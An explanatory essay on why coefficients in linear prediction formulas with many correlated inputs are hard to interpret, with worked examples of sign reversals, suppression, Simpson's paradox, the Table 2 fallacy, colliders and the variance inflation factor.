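# Why prediction formulas built from many correlated inputs resist interpretation

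## Prediction formulas and what it means to interpret them

A prediction formula estimates one quantity, the outcome, from other measured quantities, the inputs. Lenders use such formulas to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The simplest kind, a linear formula, multiplies each input by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds the products to a constant. Linear formulas are considered easy to interpret because anyone can read the coefficients, and with two or three unrelated inputs they mostly are. But when dozens of inputs rise and fall together, a formula can predict accurately even though none of its coefficients has a stable meaning.

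### Fitting a formula to data

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example with a single input. A researcher wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics, and has records from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. The fitted formula is:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

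The constant 10.46, called the intercept, is the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55. The coefficient 0.77 means predictions for two pupils one point apart in Portuguese differ by 0.77 points. A pupil with a 15 in Portuguese has a predicted mathematics grade of about 12.3.

The two numbers come from the method of least squares. For any candidate pair, the researcher can compute every pupil's predicted grade, subtract it from the actual grade, square the difference and add up the squares. Least squares picks the pair with the smallest total. Squaring keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling, and it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The method carries over unchanged to more inputs:

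predicted outcome = intercept + coefficient₁ × input₁ + coefficient₂ × input₂ + …

Least squares now chooses all the coefficients at once, which changes what each one means. The lecture notes *Interpreting Regressors* define a coefficient as the difference in the average outcome that goes with one more unit of its input, holding all the other inputs constant. The notes give the example of a formula that predicts hurdling ability from height and weight. A positive coefficient on height means only that taller people *of the same weight*, who are therefore thinner, hurdle better on average. Tall people also tend to weigh more, so the average tall hurdler may well be worse than the average short one.

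A coefficient's size also depends on its input's units. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a worked example in the documentation of the machine learning software library scikit-learn, predicts the logarithm of the wage for 534 people surveyed in 1985. Going by the raw coefficients, union membership looks like the most important input, at −0.117 for non-members against 0.035 for a year of work experience. But membership can only be 0 or 1, while experience in the sample runs from 0 to 55 years. The usual remedy is to standardize each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread. Each coefficient then gives the change in the prediction when its input rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. On that scale, age, experience and education have the most influence on the predicted wage,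 and union membership has much less.

Salih and Wang (2024) point out in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* that standardizing removes the natural units. "Per year of schooling" becomes "per 2.6 years of schooling", because 2.6 years is the standard deviation in that sample. Rescaling also does nothing about inputs that move together. Salih and Wang object that holding the other inputs constant is unrealistic when inputs change simultaneously, and the wage data support this objection. In each of the five records that scikit-learn displays, age equals schooling plus experience plus six, so none of those people could have had another year of schooling at the same age and with the same experience.

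The Pearson correlation is the standard measure of how closely two quantities move together, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For standardized quantities, it is the average of their products across all cases. If the outcome and a single input are both standardized, the input's least-squares coefficient equals their correlation. With several standardized inputs that are uncorrelated with one another, each coefficient still equals that input's correlation with the outcome, and an analyst can add or drop an input without changing the other coefficients. When the inputs are correlated, a coefficient depends on which other inputs are in the formula and can change sign when one of them is added or dropped.

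### Measuring how well it predicts

R-squared is the share of the outcome's variance that a formula accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations of the outcome from its mean. A formula that always returns the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

A high R-squared on the data used for fitting is weak evidence that a formula will predict new cases well. With enough coefficients to adjust, least squares will fit chance patterns in the sample, a failure known as overfitting. Analysts therefore fit the formula to some of the cases (the training data) and compute R-squared again on the rest (the test data). A large drop in R-squared from the training data to the test data is a sign of overfitting.

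Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, ran this check on a formula that predicts the critical temperature of superconductors, below which they lose all electrical resistance. The 81 inputs are ten statistical summaries (mean, geometric mean, range and so on) of each of eight properties of the chemical elements in the material, plus the number of elements. Many of these inputs are near-duplicates. With 200 materials per input in the training data, R-squared was 0.738 on the training data and 0.735 on the test data, so there was practically no overfitting. Yet the mean atomic mass and the geometric mean of atomic mass received coefficients of opposite sign, even though they carry nearly the same information and both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction. The test data therefore give good grounds for trusting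 the formula's predictions, but none for interpreting its terms one by one.

### Why linear formulas count as interpretable

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) lists the properties that give linear formulas their reputation for being interpretable. A linear formula is additive, meaning that its inputs do not interact and the prediction is the total of their separate contributions. Equal changes in an input also produce equal changes in the prediction everywhere. If one more year of experience adds a certain amount to the prediction for a novice, it adds the same amount for a veteran. Someone who knows how the formula responds to changes at one point therefore knows how it responds at every point. Among formulas with continuous inputs, only linear ones have this property. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, lacks it, so its behavior for one group of cases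 cannot be inferred from its behavior for another.

This is why reviews such as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) class linear models as "white-box" methods, though the same review adds that collinearity (strong linear dependence among the inputs), large size and obscure inputs make them harder to interpret. Salih and Wang reject the label. They seem mistaken in arguing that a linear formula cannot explain an individual prediction, such as one applicant's rejected mortgage, because its coefficients are averages over everybody. Multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's own value for that input gives exactly the terms that add up to that applicant's score. But their complaint about collinearity has force when the question is whether those terms mean anything outside the formula.

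Much of the disagreement comes from using "interpretability" to mean several things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides model transparency into three notions.

*Simulatability* is a property of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the coefficients and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that its meaning can't vary much. The school-grade formula is easily simulatable. A patient person could work through the 81 terms of the superconductor formula on paper, though probably without keeping them all in mind. Nobody could work through a formula with a million terms in a reasonable time.

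*Decomposability* requires each input, coefficient and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation, which rules out formulas built on anonymous or heavily processed inputs. Linear formulas appear to meet this requirement because each coefficient can be described as the strength of association between its input and the outcome, but Lipton warns that such descriptions are fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

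*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the fitting procedure. For least squares, mathematicians know that the error surface is bowl-shaped and can prove that fitting ends at a single best solution. Sharma and colleagues note that correlated inputs break this uniqueness only when some input is an exact linear combination of others, in which case infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well.

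The superconductor formula is algorithmically transparent and just about simulatable, but its decomposability is seriously in doubt. Calling it interpretable or uninterpretable is not very informative unless the sense is specified.

### Knowing the formula and learning about the world

Interpretation covers two tasks. Räz separates understanding *of* a model, which means grasping the function it computes, from understanding *with* a model, which means using it to learn about whatever the data came from. Freiesleben and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between model auditing and scientific inference.

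The school grades show the gap even in an easy case. The formula's coefficient is known exactly, at 0.77, but as an estimate of how strongly the two grades go together among pupils generally, it has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. That interval depends on the assumption that the relation is a straight line with well-behaved errors. Räz accepts Lipton's point that coefficients depend on the choice of inputs and calls it a real problem, but treats it as a problem for understanding *with* the model. On this view, a reader may know what a formula does with each input and still learn nothing reliable from its coefficients about superconductors or flu.

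To learn about the world from a model's coefficients, a researcher also needs the model to be what Freiesleben and colleagues call "elementwise representational", meaning that every part of it stands for something in the phenomenon. Their one-input formula meets this condition. A small neural network that they fit to all the available inputs predicts much better, cutting the mean squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but its internal numbers correspond to nothing identifiable in a school. Freiesleben and colleagues allow the researcher to add inputs to the linear formula as long as each part still stands for something in the world. This condition is demanding even for linear formulas. In the superconductor formula, for example, it is hard to say what in nature the opposed coefficients of two almost identical averages could stand for.

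Good prediction does not supply the missing link, for a reason that the statistician Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sets out with a standard decomposition:

expected squared prediction error = variance of the outcome + bias² + variance of the estimate

The first term on the right is noise that remains even with a correct and perfectly estimated formula. Bias is error from giving the formula the wrong form, and the last term, variance, is error from estimating its coefficients from a limited sample. Somebody testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, but somebody predicting cares only about the total and will accept some bias in exchange for a larger cut in variance. A wrong formula can therefore predict better than the correct one. For example, dropping an input with a real but weak effect may improve predictions if estimating its coefficient adds more error than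 the input removes.

Causal claims need further support, because a coefficient fitted for prediction records an association, which is not by itself the effect of changing the input. In the wage data, education has a positive coefficient. The scikit-learn documentation cautions against concluding that a policy of longer schooling would raise wages by that much, since more able people may both stay in school longer and earn more regardless of their schooling. Lipton recounts a starker case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model for pneumonia patients assigned a lower risk of death to those who also had asthma. The association was real because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait for treatment would have taken away the aggressive treatment that made the model's predictions accurate.

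### Many correlated inputs, and none that dominates

Lipton's earlier essay *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015) describes the two conditions that make linear formulas hard to interpret, one of which is having many correlated inputs. In a formula for diagnosing diabetes, one would expect sugar intake to have a positive coefficient and exercise a negative one. But if the formula also includes blood glucose, a far better predictor, the fit shifts weight onto it, and an input expected to count toward the diagnosis may count against it.

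The other condition is that no input dominates. Suppose a formula has a million inputs, as can happen in genomics, and the evidence for a prediction is spread over all of them. An explanation that names only the few largest contributions would leave out nearly everything that produced the prediction.

Each condition can occur without the other. In the diabetes formula, blood glucose might account for most of the prediction while many correlated inputs share the rest in ways nobody can interpret. A reader would still know what mainly drives the diagnosis. An example of the opposite case is a formula with 1,000 uncorrelated, standardized inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.03 on a standardized outcome. R-squared is then the sum of the squared coefficients, 1,000 × 0.0009, or 0.9, which is excellent. Adding or removing inputs doesn't change the other coefficients, and with 100,000 cases to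 fit on, the typical sampling error of each is only about 0.001. Yet any ten of the inputs together account for less than 1 percent of the variance, so there is no short explanation of why one case scores higher than another, even though each term means what it appears to mean.

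## Why a coefficient changes when other inputs enter or leave

A coefficient can change sign when a correlated input enters the formula. In *On relationship between regression models and interpretation of multiple regression coefficients*, Varaksin and Panov (2012) related air pollution in 19 boroughs of St. Petersburg to the yearly number of disease cases per 1,000 adults, measuring each pollutant in units of its maximum permitted concentration. With sulfur dioxide as the only input, its coefficient was +52. When they added carbon monoxide, the sulfur dioxide coefficient became −278. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the negative coefficient presumably does not mean that sulfur dioxide prevents disease.

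### What a coefficient measures

Carbon monoxide has a coefficient of 1,047 in the same two-input formula. There is a longer way to arrive at that number:

1. Fit a formula that predicts carbon monoxide from sulfur dioxide. Here it is 0.272 + 0.316 × sulfur dioxide.
2. Subtract this prediction from each borough's actual carbon monoxide. The remainder is positive in boroughs with more carbon monoxide than their sulfur dioxide would suggest, and negative in boroughs with less.
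3. Fit a formula that predicts disease from the remainder alone. Its coefficient is 1,047.

Fitting all the inputs at once by least squares always gives an input the same coefficient as a two-step calculation. The first step predicts that input from all the others by least squares, and the second regresses the outcome on what is left over. This is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, named after the economists Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh, who proved a version of it in 1933, and Michael Lovell, who generalized it in 1963. A least-squares coefficient therefore describes only the part of its input that the other inputs cannot predict.

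The proof for two inputs is short. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input, since otherwise some change in the coefficients would shrink them further. Leaving out the constant,

outcome = b₁ × input₁ + b₂ × input₂ + error

The remainder is input₂ minus its prediction from input₁. It is uncorrelated with input₁ and with the error, so its covariance with the outcome (the average product of their deviations from their means) is b₂ times its covariance with input₂, which equals the remainder's own variance. Dividing the remainder's covariance with the outcome by its variance therefore gives b₂. This quotient is also the coefficient in a formula whose only input is the remainder, so the two coefficients are equal.

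"Holding the other inputs constant" has an exact meaning, but that meaning depends on which other inputs are in the formula. The coefficient of carbon monoxide is 579 when it is the only input, 390 beside nitrogen dioxide, 1,047 beside sulfur dioxide and 857 beside both. Each coefficient describes a different quantity, so the later ones are not better estimates of the first. The first describes carbon monoxide itself, the second describes carbon monoxide in excess of what nitrogen dioxide predicts, and the other two follow the same pattern. Varaksin and Panov are arguing against epidemiologists who read such coefficients as the "pure" influence of each pollutant, and the −278 is good evidence for their argument. They also hold that nobody can separate the contributions of correlated pollutants. That is true of least squares by itself, but it seems too strong for a researcher who knows something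 about the causes.

With only nineteen boroughs, another sample could give quite different coefficients. This instability is a separate problem from sign reversals, which can occur even when the coefficients are calculated from exact population correlations.

### When the sign reverses

Take two standardized inputs. Write r₁₂ for the correlation between them, and r₁y and r₂y for their correlations with the outcome. The best prediction of input 2 from input 1 is r₁₂ × input 1. The remainder has variance 1 − r₁₂², and its covariance with the outcome is r₂y − r₁₂ × r₁y. By the theorem,

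coefficient of input 2 = (r₂y − r₁₂ × r₁y) / (1 − r₁₂²)

The denominator is positive, so the numerator determines the sign. The product r₁₂ × r₁y is the correlation input 2 would have with the outcome if the two were related only through input 1. If input 2's actual correlation with the outcome is positive but smaller than this product, its coefficient is negative, even though input 2 and the outcome tend to rise together.

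Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, give a numerical example of each possibility. In every example, the two inputs correlate at 0.60 and input 1 correlates with the outcome at 0.44, so the dividing line for input 2's correlation with the outcome is 0.60 × 0.44, or 0.264.

| Correlation of input 2 with outcome | Coefficient of input 1 | Coefficient of input 2 | Name of the pattern |
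|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 | redundancy |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 | negative suppression |
| 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.41 | classical suppression |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 | reciprocal suppression |

The most common pattern is redundancy, where both coefficients shrink but keep their signs. Strictly speaking, only negative suppression is a sign reversal.

A coefficient can change sign when another input enters, even if the two inputs are not strongly correlated. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) includes an example from the speech recognition model Whisper. The outcome is a score for how closely the model's internal representation of "up" resembles the ordinary preposition. The inputs are the frequency and the predictability of the phrase containing "up", and their correlation is only 0.31. The variance inflation factor, a standard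 warning sign that measures how much collinearity inflates a coefficient's sampling variance, is 1.10, barely above its minimum of 1. But frequency's correlation with the score is only −0.022, against −0.129 for predictability, and this is weak enough that adding predictability changes the coefficient of frequency from −0.09 to +0.05. Both 95 percent intervals include zero, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence about Whisper.

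One can also start from the longer formula and work out what happens when an input leaves. Suppose the analyst drops input 1. Input 1 equals some slope d times input 2, plus a part that is uncorrelated with input 2. Substituting this into the two-input formula gives

outcome = (b₂ + b₁ × d) × input₂ + terms uncorrelated with input₂

The coefficient in the short formula therefore equals the coefficient in the long one plus b₁ × d, where b₁ is the dropped input's coefficient and d is its slope on the input that stays. For sulfur dioxide this gives −278 + 1,047 × 0.316, or about 53, which matches the +52 apart from rounding. If several inputs stay, the slope comes from a formula that predicts the dropped input from all of them. If several inputs leave, each adds its own product.

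This is the omitted-variable formula, and textbooks call the added product omitted-variable bias. Calling it bias assumes that the researcher should want the longer formula, which the algebra does not support.

### A third input reverses it again

Suppose inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with the outcome. All variables are standardized, and the correlations are exact population values. When input 2 is the only input, its coefficient is +0.30. If input 2 were related to the outcome only through its correlation with input 1, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. The actual correlation is 0.10 lower, so when input 1 is added, the coefficient of input 2 becomes (0.30 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.8²), or −0.28, and the coefficient of input 1 is 0.72.

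Now add input 3, which correlates at 0.5 with input 1, at 0 with input 2 and at 0.5 with the outcome. The coefficient of input 2 returns to +0.23, and that of input 1 collapses to 0.09. The full set of possible formulas looks like this:

| Inputs in the formula | Coefficient of input 1 | Coefficient of input 2 | Coefficient of input 3 | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.25 |
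| 2 | – | 0.30 | – | 0.09 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.72 | −0.28 | – | 0.28 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.33 | – | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 3 | – | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Input 3 can change the coefficient of input 2 even though the two are uncorrelated. Once input 1 is in the formula, the change depends on how inputs 2 and 3 are related among cases with the same value of input 1, and there they have a strong negative correlation. The best prediction of input 3 from the other two is 1.389 × input 1 − 1.111 × input 2. The omitted-variable formula then gives the coefficient of input 2 without input 3 as 0.227 + 0.455 × (−1.111), which is about −0.28. It is negative because a high value of input 2 in that formula was mostly a sign that input 3 was low.

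Fit does not help us choose among these coefficients. Input 1 has the largest coefficient in the table, 0.72, yet adding it to inputs 2 and 3 raises R-squared only from 0.340 to 0.341. More data would not help either, because the table has no sampling error and every coefficient in it is correct for its own list of inputs.

### Suppressors

An input can have a large coefficient even if it is unrelated to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. The outcome is a signal, input A is the signal plus noise, and input B is the same noise. The best formula is A − B, which recovers the signal perfectly and gives B a coefficient of −1. If the signal and noise are uncorrelated and have equal variance, R-squared is 0.5 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 1 for both together.

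The weight of a truck's cargo is the truck's loaded weight minus its empty weight. In a fleet where big and small trucks carry similar loads, the empty weight alone doesn't help predict the cargo weight, so its coefficient is near zero. Adding the loaded weight to the formula changes that coefficient to −1, because the empty weight must then be subtracted.

Input B is a suppressor, meaning that it improves prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in another input. Anyone who reads the coefficients as importance will conclude that the noise matters exactly as much as the measurement that contains the signal. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that when the suppressor and the noise in the informative input are correlated but differ in scale, the suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large.

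They also give a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure rises with age. A good formula subtracts an allowance for age, because the same reading is more ordinary in an older patient. Of two patients with the same reading, the older one therefore has the lower predicted risk. An unwary doctor might take the negative coefficient on age to mean that age protects against the disease.

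The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. If a hiring formula has a nonzero weight on sex, the weight may reflect a link between sex and job performance in the data, or it may remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another input, such as a test score. Haufe and colleagues point out that we can't tell which from the weight alone. They also question whether a formula like A − B "uses" B. If someone changes B and leaves A alone, the prediction changes. But in the population, the noise changes A and B together, and the predictions do not vary with it.

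### Confounding and Simpson's paradox

Nickerson and Brown define suppression as a pattern in three correlations. A confounder, by contrast, causally influences both the input and the outcome, and so produces an association between them that is not due to the input's effect on the outcome.

Lipton's example of vaccination and flu is a case of confounding, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are vulnerable because of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Of these, 160 have had the vaccine, and so have 160 of the other 800. Among the vulnerable, 40 percent of the unvaccinated and 25 percent of the vaccinated catch flu. Among the rest, the rates are 5 and 2.5 percent. The vaccine helps both groups, yet flu is more common overall among vaccinated people (44 of 320, or 14 percent) than among unvaccinated people (48 of 680, or 7 percent). With vaccination as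 the only input, its coefficient is +6.7 percentage points. Adding an indicator for vulnerability to the formula changes the coefficient to −5.0.

When such a reversal appears in a table of counts, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox. Nickerson and Brown cite a real case from Charig and colleagues, who compared two operations for kidney stones. Percutaneous surgery, which goes in through a small puncture, succeeded in 83 percent of cases and open surgery in 78 percent. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93 against 87 percent) and large ones (73 against 69 percent). Percutaneous surgery did better overall because 270 of its 350 operations were for small stones, which are easier to treat, compared with 87 of the 350 open operations. In a linear formula for success, the coefficient of percutaneous surgery is +4.6 percentage points when it is the only input and −5.4 when stone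 size is also included.

Nickerson and Brown show that Simpson's paradox meets the same condition as negative suppression, so it is the same sign reversal with yes-or-no variables. Confounding can cause this reversal, but most confounding only makes a coefficient too large or too small, and a sign can also reverse without confounding.

Correlations alone cannot show which of these has happened. The Whisper study interprets its reversal as suppression, meaning that frequency has a negative relation to the score and the joint formula hides it. The opposite reading is that predictability confounds frequency and the joint formula corrects the error. The study rejects this reading because frequency's coefficient differs between the single-input and joint fits, but both readings imply that difference, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

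### The Table 2 fallacy

In medical papers, Table 2 often lists the coefficient of every input in a fitted formula. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) warn against reading all these coefficients as effects of the same kind.

One example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both the chance of infection and the chance of stroke, so the researcher includes them as inputs. If no other factor distorts the comparison, the coefficient of HIV measures its total effect on stroke (on a logarithmic scale of odds, since the outcome is yes or no). The coefficient of smoking measures only its direct effect, because some of its total effect runs through HIV, which the formula holds constant. The coefficient of age likewise leaves out any effect that runs through smoking or HIV. All three coefficients are correct, but someone who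 compares them as rival "risk factors" is comparing a total effect with direct effects.

The problem is worse if an unmeasured factor influences both smoking and stroke. The coefficient of HIV is still sound, because holding smoking constant removes the association between HIV and that factor, but the coefficient of smoking is now confounded. The coefficient of age is also biased, because age and the unmeasured factor both affect smoking. Among people who smoke equally, the two become associated, and the coefficient of age absorbs part of the unmeasured factor's effect. The researcher still has to include smoking to estimate the effect of HIV correctly, even though this biases the coefficient of age.

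DAGitty's tutorial *The Table 2 Fallacy* adds that a direct effect can have the opposite sign to the total effect, and that one formula usually yields at most one total effect. One exception is an experiment that randomizes several treatments independently, where each coefficient estimates the effect of its own treatment. With observational data, the remedy is a separate formula for each question. In the stroke example, Westreich and Greenland would estimate the total effect of smoking from a formula without HIV, and the total effect of age from a formula with age alone.

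The practice was still common despite the warning, according to Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, cite a review that found it prevalent in oral-health research. Researchers disagree about what to do with the other coefficients. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, advises against reporting them at all. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo would keep them as descriptions, if they are worded as "was associated with" and not "was a protective factor". They say such lists were useful for deciding what to study next in the first months of COVID-19. Their advice seems right for readers who want to know how an outcome is distributed, but the primer's is safer where somebody might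 act on the numbers.

Medical researchers usually model yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which adds up inputs in the same way but predicts the logarithm of the odds. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo note that its coefficients can change when another input enters even if there is no confounding. An analyst therefore can't infer from the change alone that the new input has corrected for confounding.

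### Whether the fullest formula has the true coefficients

One explanation is that the short formulas are incomplete. On this view, a coefficient that changes when an input enters was wrong before, and the analyst should include every available input and trust the result. The flu example supports this view because leaving out vulnerability, which belongs in the formula, makes a useful vaccine look harmful.

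But an extra input can also make a correct coefficient wrong. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who ignore the instruction to skip breakfast before a diabetes test. Their blood glucose follows the rule

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 if diabetic + random variation

How much a patient ate has no connection with whether that patient is diabetic. When carbohydrates are the only input, their coefficient is therefore zero, which correctly reflects that one breakfast doesn't cause diabetes. The coefficient becomes negative when glucose is added to the formula. With the values that Martin and Haufe assume, 10 more units of carbohydrate at the same glucose reading lower the predicted probability of diabetes by about 7 percentage points, because a large breakfast already accounts for a high reading and makes diabetes a less likely explanation. R-squared rises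 from 0.50 with glucose alone to 0.67 with both inputs. The formula with both is the better diagnostic tool, but its negative carbohydrate coefficient doesn't mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

Glucose is a collider, meaning it has two or more causes, here diabetes and breakfast. Holding a collider constant creates an association between its causes even if they were otherwise unrelated. Correlations alone are not enough to identify a collider.

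In the three-input example, even if we assume that all three inputs influence the outcome, that every relation is linear and that there are no hidden common causes, at least three causal accounts reproduce every correlation exactly. These accounts imply different changes in the outcome if someone raised input 2 by one standard deviation.

| How the inputs influence one another | Total effect of input 2 | Formula with that coefficient |
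|---|---|---|
| Inputs 2 and 3 arise independently, and both influence input 1 | +0.30 | input 2 alone, or inputs 2 and 3 |
| Input 1 influences input 3, and both influence input 2 | +0.23 | all three inputs |
| Input 1 influences input 2, and both influence input 3 | −0.28 | inputs 1 and 2 |

If inputs 2 and 3 come before input 1 in the causal order, raising input 2 adds 0.23 directly and 0.07 through input 1. If input 3 comes last, raising input 2 adds the same 0.23 directly but also lowers input 3, which subtracts 0.51. These two effects sum to −0.28, so in this case the coefficient of −0.28 may be what a policymaker needs to know, even though it looked like an artifact of leaving out input 3.

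The coefficient of input 2 in the full formula is 0.23, which equals its direct effect under all three accounts, but only because of the assumptions they share. One is that there are no hidden common causes, which the hidden factor behind smoking and stroke violates. Another is that the outcome does not influence any of the inputs, which is false in the breakfast example. Whether such assumptions hold depends on how the data came about, and adding more inputs to the formula does not settle whether they hold.

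Outside knowledge can help identify which coefficient is input 2's total effect. If input 3 was fixed before input 2 took its value, input 2 cannot influence it, which rules out −0.28. Choosing between 0.30 and 0.23 would still require knowing whether input 2 influences input 1 or the other way around.

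## How collinearity makes coefficients large, unstable and opposed in sign

Collinearity can make coefficients hard to interpret even when the list of inputs never changes. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, their coefficients may differ widely from one sample to the next, and they may also be large and opposite in sign. With enough data, the coefficients barely vary between samples, but they can still be large and opposite in sign.

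### Two nearly identical inputs

Suppose, for example, that two standardized inputs have a correlation of 0.95, and that in one sample their correlations with the outcome are 0.52 and 0.48. Least squares then gives input 1 a coefficient of (0.52 − 0.95 × 0.48) / (1 − 0.95²), which is 0.66, and input 2 a coefficient of −0.14. In another sample the correlations with the outcome are 0.48 and 0.52, and the coefficients become −0.14 and 0.66. Even if both correlations were exactly 0.50 in the population, chance would produce a gap of 0.04 or more in roughly one in seven samples of 100 cases.

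The coefficients add up to 0.51 in both samples. The reason is easier to see if we rewrite the first formula:

0.66 × input₁ − 0.14 × input₂ = 0.26 × (input₁ + input₂) + 0.40 × (input₁ − input₂)

In the other sample, the 0.26 stays the same and the 0.40 becomes −0.40. Because the inputs are so alike, their sum varies a lot from case to case (variance 3.9) and their difference varies very little (variance 0.1). A sample therefore provides plenty of information about how the outcome changes with the sum, but hardly any about the difference. With 100 cases, the standard error (typical sampling error) is 0.09 for the sum of the two coefficients and 0.54 for the gap between them.

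The negative sign can occur without sampling error. If 0.52 and 0.48 are the exact population correlations, then −0.14 is the correct coefficient, and every large sample will give something close to it. For two inputs that correlate at 0.95, the coefficients have opposite signs whenever the weaker correlation with the outcome is less than 95 percent of the stronger one. If the inputs correlate at 0.99, a gap of just over 1 percent is enough. The formula is predicting partly from the small difference between the inputs, much as the difference between a truck's loaded and empty weights gives the weight of its cargo.

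### The variance inflation factor

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem leads to a formula for the instability. Assume that the outcome is a linear formula plus noise, and that the noise has variance σ², is independent from case to case and has nothing to do with the inputs. By the theorem, an input's coefficient is the covariance of its remainder (the part that the other inputs cannot predict) with the outcome, divided by the remainder's variance. The other inputs drop out of that covariance, which leaves

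estimated coefficient = true coefficient + sum of (remainder × noise) / sum of remainder²

The last term is the sampling error. Its numerator has a variance of σ² times the sum of remainder². Dividing by the sum of remainder² divides the variance by the square of that sum, so the variance of the coefficient is σ² / sum of remainder². For a standardized input and N cases, the sum of remainder² equals N × (1 − R²ⱼ), where R²ⱼ is the R-squared of a formula that predicts this input from all the others. Therefore

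variance of the coefficient = (σ² / N) × 1 / (1 − R²ⱼ)

The final factor, 1 / (1 − R²ⱼ), is the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 for an input uncorrelated with the others. In the two-input example it is 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 10, which makes the standard error 3.2 times as large as it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. Discarding nine cases out of ten would reduce precision by about the same amount.

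Sharma and colleagues point out that textbooks usually derive this result by assuming, as above, that a linear formula generated the data. Without that assumption, the coefficients also vary because each sample contains different input values. This result then captures only part of the coefficients' variance, so real coefficients may be less stable than their inflation factors suggest.

### Directions that cost almost nothing

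With more than two inputs, the sum and the difference are not enough, so statisticians use the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of inputs. An eigenvector is a list of weights, one for each input, such that multiplying the matrix by the list gives the same list times a number, called the eigenvalue. By convention, the squares of the weights add up to one.

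Each eigenvector defines a combined quantity, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The eigenvalue is the variance of that quantity. There are as many eigenvectors as inputs, their combined quantities are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of inputs. In the two-input example, the weights (0.71, 0.71) have eigenvalue 1.95 and the weights (0.71, −0.71) have eigenvalue 0.05. Apart from scale, the two combined quantities are again the sum and the difference of the inputs.

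Now move the coefficients a distance t away from their least-squares values in the direction of an eigenvector. Every prediction changes by t times the combined quantity, whose variance is the eigenvalue λ. Since the least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every input, the average squared error rises by exactly

λ × t²

On a standardized outcome, R-squared falls by as much as the mean squared error rises. Replacing the coefficients 0.66 and −0.14 with 0.26 and 0.26 changes their difference but not their sum, and lowers R-squared only from 0.272 to 0.256. Adding 0.40 to both original coefficients moves them the same distance, but changes their sum and not their difference. This lowers R-squared by 0.62, so the formula predicts worse than the outcome's mean would.

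Sharma and colleagues call the directions in which the coefficients can change with little effect on the error "soft modes", after the movements of a physical system that take little energy. The many formulas along these directions that predict almost equally well belong to a Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error.

Least squares calculates the coefficient of each combined quantity by dividing its covariance with the outcome by its eigenvalue, λ, so a tiny eigenvalue greatly magnifies any error in the covariance. The variance of the coefficient is σ² / (N × λ). Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, showed that least-squares coefficients are too large on average, because the expected sum of their squares is the true sum plus the total of these variances. If the true coefficients of the two inputs were both 0.26, their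 squares would add up to 0.13. In estimates from 100 cases, that sum would average 0.28.

This magnification does not carry over to the predictions. The variance of the coefficient estimates in each direction is σ² / (N × λ), and each unit of squared error in that direction adds λ to the expected squared prediction error. Multiplying the two gives σ² / N, whatever the eigenvalue λ. An unstable direction therefore adds no more to the expected prediction error than a stable one, and the total depends only on the noise, the number of inputs and the number of cases.

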